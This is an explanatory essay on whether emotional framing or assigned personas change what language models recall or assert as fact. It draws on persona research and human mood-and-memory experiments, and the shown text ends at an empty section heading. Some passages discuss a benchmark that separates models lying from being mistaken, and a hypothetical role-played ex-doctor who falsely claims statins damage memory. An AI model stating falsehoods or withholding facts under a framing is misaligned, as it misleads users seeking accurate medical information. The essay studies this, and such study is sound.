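# Does an Induced Persona or Emotional Framing Bias What Language Models Recall as Fact?

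## What it would mean for a mood or a role to change recalled facts

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with extra training for conversation, and people often ask them factual questions about subjects such as medicines, tax rules and history. Some users are calm, others are frightened or furious, and some have told the model to answer as a pirate. The text that the model receives is called the prompt. *Emotional framing* is emotional wording around a question that leaves its factual content unchanged. It can be in the user's own voice or assign a mood to the model. A *persona* is the character a model speaks as, which can come from a prompt, a round of training or the course of a conversation.

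A model's account of the facts about a drug may change with who is asking or the persona it adopts, even though the facts themselves stay the same. A phrase like "biased recall" conflates at least four different ways that account could change.

### One question, three ways of asking

Statins, for example, are widely prescribed to lower cholesterol. Large randomised trials show that they reduce heart attacks and strokes caused by blocked blood vessels, according to Oxford Population Health. About one person in 50 who takes the drug for five years avoids a serious event as a result, according to NHS 111 Wales. Statins also cause some harms, most of them small. The University of Sydney's *Statins not responsible for most reported side effects* (2026) reports muscle symptoms in 1 percent of people during the first year, and a slight rise in blood sugar that can bring diabetes on sooner in people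 already at high risk. Package leaflets also list memory loss, but the trials give no good evidence that statins cause it. Each year, 0.2 percent of people on a statin reported memory or cognitive trouble, the same share as among people on a dummy pill.

Three users ask a model for the benefits and risks of taking a statin. The first asks plainly. The second adds that they have been lying awake, terrified of the new prescription. The third begins by telling the model to play a bitter ex-doctor who has lost all faith in medicine. The answers below are invented to show what could differ.

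In a *presentation effect*, the facts stay the same but their order, emphasis, hedging or tone changes. For example, the frightened user might get every fact that the plain user got, but with the reassurance first and the muscle symptoms mentioned gently in a subordinate clause.

Suppose instead that the answer focuses on muscle pain and blood sugar and doesn't mention heart attacks. Every sentence is true, but the framing has changed which true facts the model brings up. This is a *selection effect*. It is the closest counterpart to what psychologists call mood-congruent recall, in which people better remember material whose emotional tone matches their mood.

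The ex-doctor, meanwhile, says that statins damage memory. This is an *assertion effect*, in which the framing changes what the model states as true, whether or not it could still produce the right answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) starts from an extreme case, a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, says the opposite. Few people would conclude from the role-play alone that the model could no longer recall the correct answer.

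An *access effect* is what the word "recall" most naturally suggests, and it is harder to spot. The frightened user asks what share of people get muscle symptoms in the first year. The model is trying to answer correctly, and it gives 5 percent, although it reliably gives 1 percent when the same question comes without the fear. The framing has made the model less able to produce a fact. (It could also make a model more able to produce one.)

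A single answer seldom shows which effect produced it. The wrong 5 percent might come from a lost fact or from a character's exaggeration. The model might have been unable to recall the heart attacks, or it might have recalled them and left them out. Presentation also overlaps with selection, since changing "1 percent" to "some people" both softens the tone and removes a fact. Not every difference is a fault, since a good doctor also changes the order of topics for a terrified patient.

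*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of telling a model that lies from one that is merely wrong. Ren and colleagues ask about a fact neutrally several times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They also ask under a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. They count a false belief as inaccuracy and a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie. The same comparison would separate the ex-doctor's nonsense about memory from real ignorance, although Ren and colleagues exclude obvious role-play from their examples, and a character the user asked for is not exactly lying to that user. The lopsided but true answer would not count as a lie, because the benchmark covers explicit falsehoods but not deception by withholding.

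### How a model recalls a fact

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, writes the basic operation of a language model as a conditional probability, P(token | preceding text), where a token is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, a huge collection of internal numbers, until these probabilities fit the training text. The model stores what it has learned about statins, for example, in the same weights as its grammar, and Janik compares this storage to human long-term memory. *Parametric knowledge* means the facts a model can produce from its weights, without documents or search.

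Suppose the model has written "In the first year, muscle symptoms affect about". It might give "one" a probability of 0.85 and "five" 0.08, and spread the rest over other words. These probabilities depend on everything in the context, including the instructions, the user's fear, the ex-doctor's bitterness, and the words the model has already written, so any framing can in principle change the answer.

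Whether such a shift shows up in the answers depends partly on how the software picks words. If it draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, a fall from 0.85 to 0.75 for "one" changes about one answer in ten. If it always takes the most likely word, the same fall changes nothing, because "one" is still the most likely. Small shifts can have larger effects in long answers, because an opening such as "Honestly, I'd never touch the things" is context for every word after it.

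Recall also depends on how a question is asked, even when no mood or role is involved. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model has stored from what it can retrieve. In their example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there.

Their test works fact by fact. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the fact, and ask it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about it. For each question *q* they collect eight responses and compute a grade *g(q)*, the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark right or wrong. If *E* is the set of these passage tasks and *Q* is a set of four ordinary questions about the same fact (two phrasings in each direction), then

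- the model *encodes* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in *E*;
- the model *knows* the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in *Q*.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The recall criterion is strict, since one bad phrasing out of four makes a fact "unknown", and a looser rule would shrink the gap. Still, an access effect can exist only if there is a gap between storage and retrieval. Calderon and colleagues varied phrasing and direction but not mood, so their result does not show whether fear or bitterness affects that gap.

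The gap between what a model encodes and what it expresses can be very wide. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that a model encodes but does not express, which it calls hidden knowledge, describes cases in which a model's internal states identify the correct answer but the model almost never generates it, even over a large number of attempts.

### Ways of putting a model in a mood or a role

Researchers and users have several means of inducing a framing, and they differ in what they touch.

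- The user voices an emotion, as the frightened patient does.
- The prompt assigns an emotion to the model: it is to answer as if furious, or in despair.
- The prompt assigns a role. Sturgeon and colleagues spell out a historical figure's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. They also try a sidelong method, up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a life, which evoke the figure without giving the name.
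- The prompt describes the user as, say, a retired nurse or a twelve-year-old. The model keeps its own character and writes for a different reader.
- *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For one of their methods, Sturgeon and colleagues use 300 questions with in-character answers for each figure.
- A *steering vector* is a direction added to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, to make its output more of some kind, such as angrier.
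- A long conversation can produce *persona drift*, a gradual move away from the model's default character over many turns, without an instruction to change.

To make a steering vector, researchers usually average a model's activations over texts that have some quality, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. The difference is a direction *d*. While the model is writing, they replace an activation *v* with *v + m·d*, where the multiplier *m* sets the strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. In *Persona vectors*, Anthropic researchers looked for vectors of this kind that control character traits.

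A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't damage the stored facts, and the model behaves as before once the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so if accuracy falls afterwards, the training may have damaged those facts. A role prompt is also an instruction, so a model that talks rubbish while playing an ex-doctor may be doing what the user asked. A user who expresses fear gives no such instruction. Describing the user can also change what counts as a good answer. A nurse and a child need different amounts of detail, so a difference between the answers they get is weak evidence of bias.

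### The model as a mixture of speakers

There is a simple account of how a framing could make answers worse while every fact stays where it was. The training text comes from many kinds of writer, some careful and some not. A model that predicts text well has to work out from the context what kind of writer it is dealing with, and continue accordingly. Write *z* for a possible speaker. Then

P(answer | question, context) = Σ_z P(answer | question, z) × P(z | context)

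The probability of the answer is the average of each possible speaker's chance of giving it, weighted by how probable that speaker is in this context.

Suppose a model mixes two speakers, a reliable one who is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one who is right 30% of the time. With a plain question, the model gives them weights of 95% and 5%, so its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87. A bitter framing moves the weights to 70% and 30%, which lowers accuracy to 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72. The model has lost no knowledge, and the reliable speaker is still right 90% of the time. Accuracy falls because that speaker now has less weight.

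The fall from 87% to 72% does not by itself show that the weights shifted. The total would also fall to 72% if the weights stayed at 95 and 5 and the reliable speaker's accuracy dropped from 90% to about 74%. A shift in weights is an assertion effect, because the right answer is still available to a speaker who tries to give it, while a drop in the reliable speaker's accuracy is an access effect. Telling the two apart takes further measurement.

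The framing lowers the odds on the reliable speaker from 19:1 to 7:3, a factor of about eight. By Bayes' rule, the bitter wording must then be about eight times as likely to appear before an unreliable speaker's text as before a reliable one's. On this account, a second, independent framing of the same strength would lower accuracy from 72% to about 43%, nearly double the drop caused by the first, and a third would lower it to 32%, close to the floor.

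Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They used it to explain why a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" will complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The model infers from the examples what sort of document it is in. Their mixture is over hidden "concepts", not speakers, and their proof covers an artificial kind of training text.

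Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to truthfulness in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They proposed that truthful sources share features of style and content, that models learn this cluster as a truthful persona, and that a question can trigger either the truthful persona or the untruthful one. They tested Alpaca, a small early chat model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They could predict whether an answer would be truthful with moderate success (an F1 score of about 65%) from the model's activations on the question, before it began to answer. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers raised the share of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not produce a similar gain. These results fit a general switch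 between truthful and untruthful answering better than they fit newly learned facts, although Joshi and colleagues concede that a model could exploit superficial patterns in TruthfulQA, such as how often the right answer is "no".

Bigelow and colleagues made the account quantitative. In their version, context acts as evidence about which concept is in play, a steering vector changes the prior probability of that concept, and the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, their formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. But the main tests measured whether the model would make statements typical of, for example, a narcissist, so they show that context can shift a character along a predictable curve, not that factual answers shift with it.

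The broadest statement is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In their account, early training teaches a model a distribution over characters, later training shifts that distribution towards a helpful Assistant, and the context of each conversation shifts it again. In one experiment they cite, other researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claim that the United States has 38 states. The training probably did not erase the model's knowledge of the other twelve states.

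Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is, and they point out that some errors have nothing to do with character. If someone in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted a character who gets it wrong, or may not know the correct temperature. The mixture account explains the error in the first case but does little to explain it in the second.

The formula remains a hypothesis for other reasons too. If speakers can be defined freely enough, it is ordinary probability theory and could fit almost anything. Its testable claim is that a framing changes only the weights and leaves each speaker's accuracy alone, which an access effect would violate. The model also might not average at all. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model settles on the single most likely concept. In the worked example,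 accuracy would then be 90% at weights of 95 and 5, stay at 90% at 70 and 30, and drop abruptly to 30% once the unreliable speaker became the more likely one.

One set of weights is also unlikely to work for all models. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a described person at a time and measured how far the odds between two answers moved. The patterns they fitted to one model usually added little to predictions about another, and often became less useful when the prompt was reworded. Their questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgments, so the findings apply to facts only by analogy.

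Two units recur in the experiments. A *percentage point* is a unit for the difference between two percentages. A fall from 87% to 72% is a fall of 15 percentage points, or about 17 percent. *Effect size d*, common in psychology, is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If calm people recall an average of 12 words from a list, sad people recall 10, and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 0.5. This *d* is unrelated to the steering direction. Converting between the two units requires the standard deviation of the scores.

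## Human experiments on mood and memory

Psychologists have tested for decades whether mood changes memory, and they distinguish two effects. *Mood-congruent recall* is better recall of material whose tone matches the person's current mood, as when a sad person remembers a funeral more readily than a picnic. *Mood-dependent memory* is better recall when the mood at retrieval matches the mood at learning, whatever the tone of the material. For example, someone who learned a list of kitchen utensils while sad would remember it better when sad again.

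An angry prompt reaches a language model after training, so its nearest human counterpart is a mood that starts after learning, just before recall. Many experiments instead put people in a mood before they learn the material, so differences in what they later remember may come from what they paid attention to while learning.

### Two accounts of how a mood reaches memory

Stanford psychologist Gordon Bower proposed an associative network theory in 1981. In this theory, memory is a network of nodes, one for each concept, event or emotion, with links between nodes that have been active together. The node for sadness has links to a tearful expression, to words such as "miserable", and to events that happened while the person was sad. When something makes the person sad, that node becomes active and activation spreads along its links. A memory that has already received some activation needs less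 help from other cues to come to mind. Opposite emotions also inhibit each other (Faul and LaBar, 2023, *Mood-congruent memory revisited*), so sadness makes sad memories easier to recall and happy ones harder.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a memory comes to mind once its activation reaches 1. The question "What did you do last summer?" raises the memories of a picnic and a funeral to 0.8 each. A sad mood adds 0.3 to the funeral, so the person remembers the funeral but not the picnic. But the question "Where did your family have its picnic last August?" might by itself raise the picnic to 1.5, so the person would remember it in any mood. On this reading, mood should matter most when the question is vague.

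The rival account, affect-as-information, comes from Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. In their view, people making a judgment often ask themselves how they feel about the thing instead of searching their memories for relevant facts, and they may mistake a feeling they already had for a reaction to it. *Memory in and about Affect* (Eich, Geraerts and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment in which Schwarz and Clore telephoned people with unexpected questions, which gave those people little time or reason to think hard. In another experiment, people leaving a cinema filled in an attitude survey, and those who had just seen a happy film gave much more positive answers than those who had seen a sad one.

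A frightened patient might call statins "very risky" under either Bower's account or Schwarz and Clore's. In Bower's account, fear makes the muscle symptoms easier to recall than the prevented heart attacks. In Schwarz and Clore's, the patient treats the fear itself as evidence of risk, and their memory of the facts could be unaffected. A researcher can't tell which explanation applies from a risk rating alone. A list of the facts the patient remembers is more informative, because fear alone wouldn't lead the patient to mention muscle pain.

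### The main procedures

*Mood-congruent memory in healthy adults* (Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 studies, 55 of which used a *mood induction*, a procedure that puts participants in a chosen mood. Some experimenters hypnotise people and have them relive a happy or sad event. Others use film clips, music, or the Velten procedure, in which participants read statements about themselves that suggest a particular mood. Most then ask participants to rate how they feel, but 13 of the 68 studies had no measure of mood.

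The standard memory test is free recall of a mixed list. Participants hear or read pleasant and unpleasant words, and later report as many as they can in any order. The induction can come before learning, before recall, or both. If *P* is the number of pleasant words recalled and *N* the number of unpleasant ones, then

congruence = (P − N) in the happy group − (P − N) in the sad group

For example, if happy people recall 7 pleasant and 5 unpleasant words and sad people recall 6 of each, the congruence is (7 − 5) − (6 − 6) = 2 words. The subtraction is necessary because people may favour pleasant words in any mood, and one group may recall more of everything.

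In studies of autobiographical recall, experimenters give participants cue words, often neutral nouns such as "ship" or "street", and ask them to recall an event from their own lives and rate how pleasant it was. *Output order effects in autobiographical memory in old age* describes an experiment in which people first recalled the most shocking experience of their lives, which lowered their mood. The memories they then produced in response to cue words were more negative. This task tests which memories people select. Someone who answers "ship" with a miserable ferry crossing may still remember pleasant ones, and the experimenter usually can't check whether the crossing was miserable.

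Word-stem completion tests memory indirectly. Participants study a list that includes, say, "cancer" and "candy". Later they complete the letters "can" to make a word, without having to think back to the list. Depressed people tend to complete more stems with studied negative words than with studied positive ones, according to Eich and colleagues. *A meta-analytic review of mood-congruent implicit memory in depressed mood (2014)* pooled 20 studies of indirect tests and also found that depressed groups favoured negative information.

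The fourth procedure uses misleading questions after an event. Participants watch a scene, and later some of them answer a questionnaire that contains a false detail, such as a stop sign that wasn't in the scene. The experimenter then tests their memory of the scene and counts how many false details they accept. Unlike a cue-word test, this test has right and wrong answers.

### How large the effect is

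*Mood-congruent recall of affectively toned stimuli* (Matt, Vázquez and Campbell, 1992) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Its effect size *d* compares recall of positive and negative items within a group. A value above zero means the group recalled positive items better.

| Group | *d* |
|---|---|
| No mood induction | 0.15 |
| Induced elation | 0.08 (p < .10) |
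| Subclinical depression | −0.02 |
| Induced depression | −0.12 |
| Clinical depression | −0.19 |

Ordinary volunteers slightly favoured positive items, while people with clinical depression slightly favoured negative ones. Scores after induced sadness were 0.27 standard deviations lower than scores with no induction. If the standard deviation were 4 words, as in the earlier example of *d*, the difference would be about one word.

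Induced elation, on the other hand, gave no larger positive bias than no induction. Its figure is slightly smaller and not statistically significant at the .05 level. One possible reason is that volunteers tend to arrive in a fairly good mood, so a funny film may not improve it much. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, found this good initial mood in both a student sample and a national one. But comparisons between rows of this table are weak evidence, because the groups came largely from different studies, with different word lists, delays and inductions. Any of those differences could produce a gap of 0.07, and they could also account for part of the larger gap of 0.27.

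The figures for depression need separate handling because a depressed person has usually been in a low mood for weeks, during learning as well as recall, and may have trouble concentrating. In *Depression and Episodic Memory Across the Adult Lifespan*, James, Weiss-Cowie and colleagues analysed 995 effect sizes from 205 studies and found that depression went with poorer memory for positive and neutral items, but not for negative ones. The negative bias therefore seems to be largely a weaker memory for positive material. Eich and colleagues report that the bias disappears once the depressive episode is over.

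Most of the 68 studies in the review by Latgé-Tovar and colleagues found mood-congruent memory. This count is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the review included only published work and journals have often preferred positive results. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect. In one exception, experimenters found the usual effect with strongly emotional words but the reverse with mildly emotional ones. Others showed people pleasant and unpleasant photographs and found an effect only for isolated pictures. Mood made no difference when the pictures belonged to thematic groups, which give a person another way to recall each picture. This is roughly what the network theory predicts if a theme acts as a strong cue.

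### Mood-dependent memory is harder to find

Bower and two colleagues demonstrated mood-dependent memory in 1978. Each participant learned one word list while happy and another while sad. Participants recalled 70% of the words when their moods at learning and recall matched, and 46% when they didn't. In the same series, two simpler experiments with a single list had found no such effect.

Bower and Mayer (1985), in *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, tried to repeat the version of the experiment that had succeeded. They selected 48 people who were easy to hypnotise. Each person relived a happy or sad event under hypnosis and learned 16 words (eight pleasant and eight unpleasant), then learned another 16 after a second mood induction. After a break of about ten minutes, a third induction put them in one of the earlier moods, and they had three minutes to recall each list. Some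 people had the same mood throughout. Others learned the second list in the opposite mood and were tested in either their first mood or their second.

The moods were strong, averaging about 6 on a scale where 6 or 7 meant very intense, but people didn't remember more when their mood at recall matched their mood during learning. Those whose moods matched retained 40% of the first list's words if their mood had never changed, and 49% if it had changed and changed back. Those who recalled the list in the opposite mood retained 53%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Bower and Mayer found mood dependence on one complicated measure out of several, but they regarded it as suspect and called the phenomenon "an evanescent will-o'-the-wisp". These results counted against Bower's own theory, which treats a mood as a cue for whatever the person learned in that mood.

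In the same experiment, people learned pleasant words better when happy and unpleasant words better when sad, and the effect was strong. But for the 32 people who experienced two different moods, their mood during recall had no comparable effect on which kind of word they retained. If mood works mainly during learning, these experiments are less useful for predicting how an emotional prompt will affect a model that has already been trained.

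Other experiments from 1975 to 1985 did find mood-dependent memory, more often with positive than with negative moods. Effects were larger when experimenters used real-life events, contrasted a positive mood with a negative one, or paid participants. They were also larger in small samples, a common sign of selective publication, since a small experiment needs a large effect to reach statistical significance and get published.

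Mood can affect memory even when it changes after learning. *Mood During Consolidation Retroactively Biases Memory for Past Emotional Events* reports experiments in which people saw emotional material, then went through a happy or sad mood induction, and took a memory test at least a day later. The change in mood shifted their memory of the material's emotional tone toward the new mood and improved recognition of items that matched that mood. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because its weights don't change in the hours after it reads a prompt.

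### False memories and misleading questions

A mood that makes some concepts more active might also produce memories of things that never happened. In one experiment that Faul and LaBar review, people learned lists of related words, each built around a word that was left out, such as an obvious fear word in a list about fear. People made fearful before learning falsely recalled the missing words from the fear lists, and angry people falsely recalled those from the anger lists. A control group showed no bias. Faul and LaBar therefore count false memory for mood-matching "lures" as a form of mood-congruent memory, alongside better accuracy for real items.

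This finding is closely relevant to language models because it concerns false memories, not just which true memories people recall. But participants were already in that mood when they learned the words, and the word they falsely remembered was the one the whole list suggested. The finding doesn't show that a frightened person will invent frightening facts about a subject they know well.

Mood may also change how much people rely on their knowledge of what usually happens. Bless, Clore and colleagues (1996), in *Mood and the Use of Scripts*, played people a story about going out for dinner and then tested which details they recognised. Happy people made more "intrusion errors" than sad people, meaning that they more often accepted details that are typical of a dinner out but weren't in the story. A typical detail, such as a waiter bringing the menu, isn't especially cheerful, so the network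 of emotional associations doesn't readily explain the result. A better explanation is that happy people rely more on general knowledge, while sad people pay closer attention to specific details.

In 2005, Joseph Forgas and colleagues tested a similar idea with misleading questions, in three experiments that Eich and colleagues describe. In the first, participants looked at pictures of a car crash and a wedding party. An hour later, they wrote about a happy, sad or neutral experience from their past, to put them in that mood, and answered a questionnaire that did or didn't contain false details about the scenes. After some other tasks, they took a memory test. The false details made participants less accurate on average, but a positive mood strengthened this effect and a negative mood almost eliminated it.

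In the second experiment, students in a lecture hall saw an intruder stage an aggressive confrontation with the lecturer. A week later, Forgas and colleagues induced a mood in the students and gave them a questionnaire with or without false details. Negative mood again almost eliminated the misinformation effect. It also improved the students' ability to tell true details from false ones, so they weren't just saying "no" more often. In the third experiment, people watched a video of a wedding or a robbery, and some were told to control their feelings. These instructions made people generally more cautious but did not reduce the influence of mood.

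These effects on accuracy are large, but they aren't effects of mood on retrieval, because Forgas and colleagues induced the mood just before people read the false details. Sad people seem to have been better at noticing that the questionnaire didn't fit the scene. The closest parallel for a language model is a user's question that contains a false premise, which the model may accept or correct.

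Mood at retrieval can produce a different pattern. Mirandola and Toffalini (2016), in *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval*, showed people photographs of everyday events and induced a positive, negative or neutral mood before the memory test. Both emotional groups recognised more of the real photographs and accepted fewer false ones than the neutral group. The improvement depended on arousal, or how stirred up people felt, rather than on whether the feeling was pleasant. But in experiments with lists of related words, high arousal went with worse accuracy, as happy and angry people produced more false memories than serene, sad or neutral people. We can't predict from these results alone whether an emotional framing would make a witness more or less reliable, because the effect depends on the task and on when the mood begins.

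### When mood should matter

Forgas proposed the *affect infusion model* in 1995 to explain why mood effects appear in some experiments and not in others. "Affect infusion" is his term for a mood's tendency to colour memories, thoughts and judgments. How much of it occurs depends on how a person goes about answering, and Forgas distinguishes four strategies:

- *Direct access* means retrieving a ready-made answer, such as a long-settled opinion of a famous politician. Mood should have no effect.
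- *Motivated processing* means searching selectively to reach a goal, as when a job applicant says what the employer wants to hear. Mood should have little effect, or the person may work against it.
- *Heuristic processing* means making a quick judgment with little effort. The person uses the mood as a shortcut, as in the affect-as-information account.
- *Substantive processing* means building an answer from several memories and inferences. The mood makes some of that material more available, as in Bower's network.

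According to Forgas, people use the strategy that takes the least effort and is adequate for the task. Surprisingly, his model implies that someone who thinks longer and more carefully about a hard question can be more influenced by mood than someone who answers an easy one immediately.

Experiments suggest that mood affects judgments more when they require more thought. Constantine Sedikides asked people in happy, sad or neutral moods to evaluate descriptions of themselves. Mood affected their views of peripheral traits, which they had to think about, but not of central traits, on which they already had a settled view. Forgas had happy and sad people judge fictional characters, some typical and some with odd combinations of traits, such as a surfer who loves Italian opera. People spent longer reading about the odd characters, and mood had a greater effect on how much they liked them.

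The reading times are separate evidence that people were thinking harder. Without such evidence, the model is difficult to refute, because a researcher who finds a mood effect can say that participants used substantive processing, and one who finds nothing can say that they used direct access. *A Systematic Review of the Recent Evidence Testing the Affect Infusion Model* covers 24 papers, 21 of which support the model, but it also calls for direct comparisons with rival theories and for more work on specific emotions. Anger and fear are both negative, and a model that divides moods into good and bad explains little about how their effects differ. Eich and colleagues also point out a conflict with research on depression, which finds that negative mood turns attention inwards, whereas in the affect infusion model it turns attention outwards to external detail.

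Factual questions fall at both ends of Forgas's scale. A person can answer "What is the capital of France?" by direct access, but has to search for, choose and combine information to answer "What should I know about statins?" If something similar holds for language models, emotional framing should change open-ended answers more than short ones. This prediction rests on an analogy, and the ways a model produces answers may not divide up as Forgas's strategies do.

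### Recall that goes against the mood

Sad people sometimes recall happier memories than happy people do. Gerrod Parrott and John Sabini found this in the laboratory and in everyday settings. Students tended to feel happier on clear days than on cloudy ones, but when asked for a memory from high school, they recalled mostly pleasant events on cloudy days and mostly unpleasant ones on clear days.

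One explanation is that people use memory to repair their moods. In another experiment, which Greenberg and Meiran (2014), in *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency*, describe, people in a sad mood recalled two events from their lives. Most chose a happy event as the second, and most of those said that they had done so deliberately to feel better. Greenberg and Meiran themselves showed 42 students sad and happy film clips, and after each one asked for memories of the opposite kind. Students who had received instructions to immerse themselves in their feelings took 9.3 seconds to find the first such memory, against 4.4 seconds for those told to stay detached. A person's goals and involvement can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of a mood. A language model has no evident need to cheer itself up, so mood repair is a poor guide to its behaviour.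 (It may still imitate people who do it.)

Awareness of the procedure also affects the results. Eich and colleagues report two studies in which students recalled events from their lives in either a beautiful Japanese garden or a small, dark basement office. Overall, the setting did not affect how pleasant the recalled events were. Students who realised that the setting might affect their mood did recall more pleasant events in the garden, but the others tended slightly in the opposite direction. Some of the congruence in such experiments may therefore come from *demand characteristics*, cues that reveal the expected result to participants.

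Prati and Saucet carried out the most direct recent test with factual answers. They examined whether people remember good news about themselves because they are in a good mood or because they want to think well of themselves, which is called motivated memory. In a laboratory in Lyon, participants took an intelligence test and learned how they compared with three randomly chosen people from their group. Feedback was positive if they had beaten at least two of the three. A month later, 294 of them watched a neutral, positive or negative film clip and then tried to recall how many of the three had ranked above them. A correct answer paid two euros. The clips worked very well, with average ratings on a nine-point scale of pleasantness of 7.56 after the positive clips, 5.36 after the neutral ones and 1.80 after the negative ones.

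Prati and Saucet also ran an online survey of 753 people, representative of the US population, with a gap of about ten days. They compared people whose usual mood was above the median with those below it, and didn't induce a mood.

| Mood at recall | Correct after positive feedback | Correct after negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, neutral clip | 89% | 75% |
| Laboratory, positive clip | 82% | 71% |
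| Laboratory, negative clip | 88% | 77% |
| Survey, higher mood | 72% | 65% |
| Survey, lower mood | 74% | 63% |

People recalled positive feedback better in every row, including the rows for negative moods. The evidence for negative moods is stronger in the survey (p = .011) than in the laboratory (p = .079). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which are more lenient because they test for a difference in only one direction.

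The word-list formula for mood congruence also works with these percentages. It gives (82 − 71) − (88 − 77) = 0 percentage points for the laboratory experiment and (72 − 65) − (74 − 63) = −4 for the survey, so neither shows any sign of congruence. However, the estimates are imprecise. The reported *p*-values imply standard errors of roughly 12 points for the laboratory experiment and 7 for the survey, so the laboratory experiment could have missed even a 20-point effect.

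The result weakens any claim that people in a bad mood generally recall bad news better. It is less of a problem for Forgas's affect infusion model, which wouldn't predict much mood congruence in this task, because retrieving a single number between zero and three leaves little room for open-ended construction. Motivated memory has no clear parallel in a language model, but positive facts may still be easier to recall in all conditions, and an experiment with no neutral condition could mistake this for an effect of a cheerful framing.

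### Moods and general knowledge

Nearly all of this research concerns words that people learned a few minutes earlier or events from their own lives. Latgé-Tovar and colleagues reviewed 68 studies, of which 43 tested verbal material such as word lists and stories, 21 tested autobiographical memory and one tested pictures. A model's knowledge of statins is more like what psychologists call *semantic memory*, a person's general knowledge of the world. Only six of the studies used indirect tests, some of which draw on general knowledge.

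Three of those six are among the best evidence for a selection effect in what people know. In *Mood-congruent recall and natural mood*, Mayer and McCormick (1995) report these three studies, which tested a total of 614 people in whatever mood they happened to be in. One task asked for a word that fit a category and began with a given letter, such as a kind of weather beginning with *c*. "Clear", "cloudy" and "cold" are all correct, but some are more cheerful than others. Another task asked for an association to a word, beginning with either of two letters, so "marriage" might lead to "love" or "divorce". In all three studies, people's answers tended to match their moods, though none of these answers was false. People had no list to learn, so the effect can't come from learning one in a particular mood, and there was no mood induction from which they could guess what the experimenters wanted.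 But the moods were not assigned at random, so lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people might explain part of the result.

Wen (2022) reported a similar pattern after inducing positive or negative moods in 60 students. The students retrieved more general knowledge that matched their mood, and the result was clearer in the negative group. The study is small and needs replication before anyone puts much weight on it.

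Neutral trivia questions can test whether a mood makes facts harder to recall, but they can't test mood congruence, because their answers have no emotional tone. In one experiment, 68 people looked at and described emotional photographs to induce a happy or sad mood, then were asked 200 trivia questions, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Before answering each question, they judged whether they knew the answer. Mood affected retrieval only when people believed they knew it. In another experiment, 60 young adults read sentences that put them in an elated, neutral or gloomy mood, then answered questions that required either a known fact or an inference from several facts. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers.

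That second result is only weak evidence against an access effect. With about 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is at least about 0.9. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.27, the gap between induced sadness and no induction in the meta-analysis, it would need more than 200 people in each group. In fluency tests, which ask for as many words as possible that start with a given letter or belong to a given category, people did produce fewer words after a sad induction than before it. But these tests depend heavily on concentration and an organised search, so a lower score doesn't mean that any particular word has become unavailable.

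Gross and Bayen (2017) used difficult knowledge questions to study hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's earlier guess as closer to the truth after learning the answer. All three groups showed the bias, whether they were in a neutral mood, in an induced negative mood or had symptoms of depression. A statistical model of the answers suggested that only the people with symptoms were more inclined than those in a neutral mood to reconstruct a forgotten guess from the correct answer. That group had just 19 people, but its difference from the induced-mood group is another reason not to treat a brief induction as a mild form of depression.

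Mood also affects how people estimate things they don't know. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* (Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues, 1992) reports three studies, the largest with 1,065 people, in which happy people judged pleasant events more likely. For example, they thought good weather more likely, although their mood had no bearing on it. A frightened patient who has never learned how often statins cause muscle symptoms might similarly overestimate the figure, which would be an error of estimation rather than memory.

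## Human experiments on pretended moods and assigned viewpoints

The human experiments most like prompting a model to answer as a furious customer are those in which people act out a mood or remember something from another person's point of view. Mood induction experiments are less similar because they change how people feel, whereas the prompt instructs the model to play a role.

### Acting happy or sad

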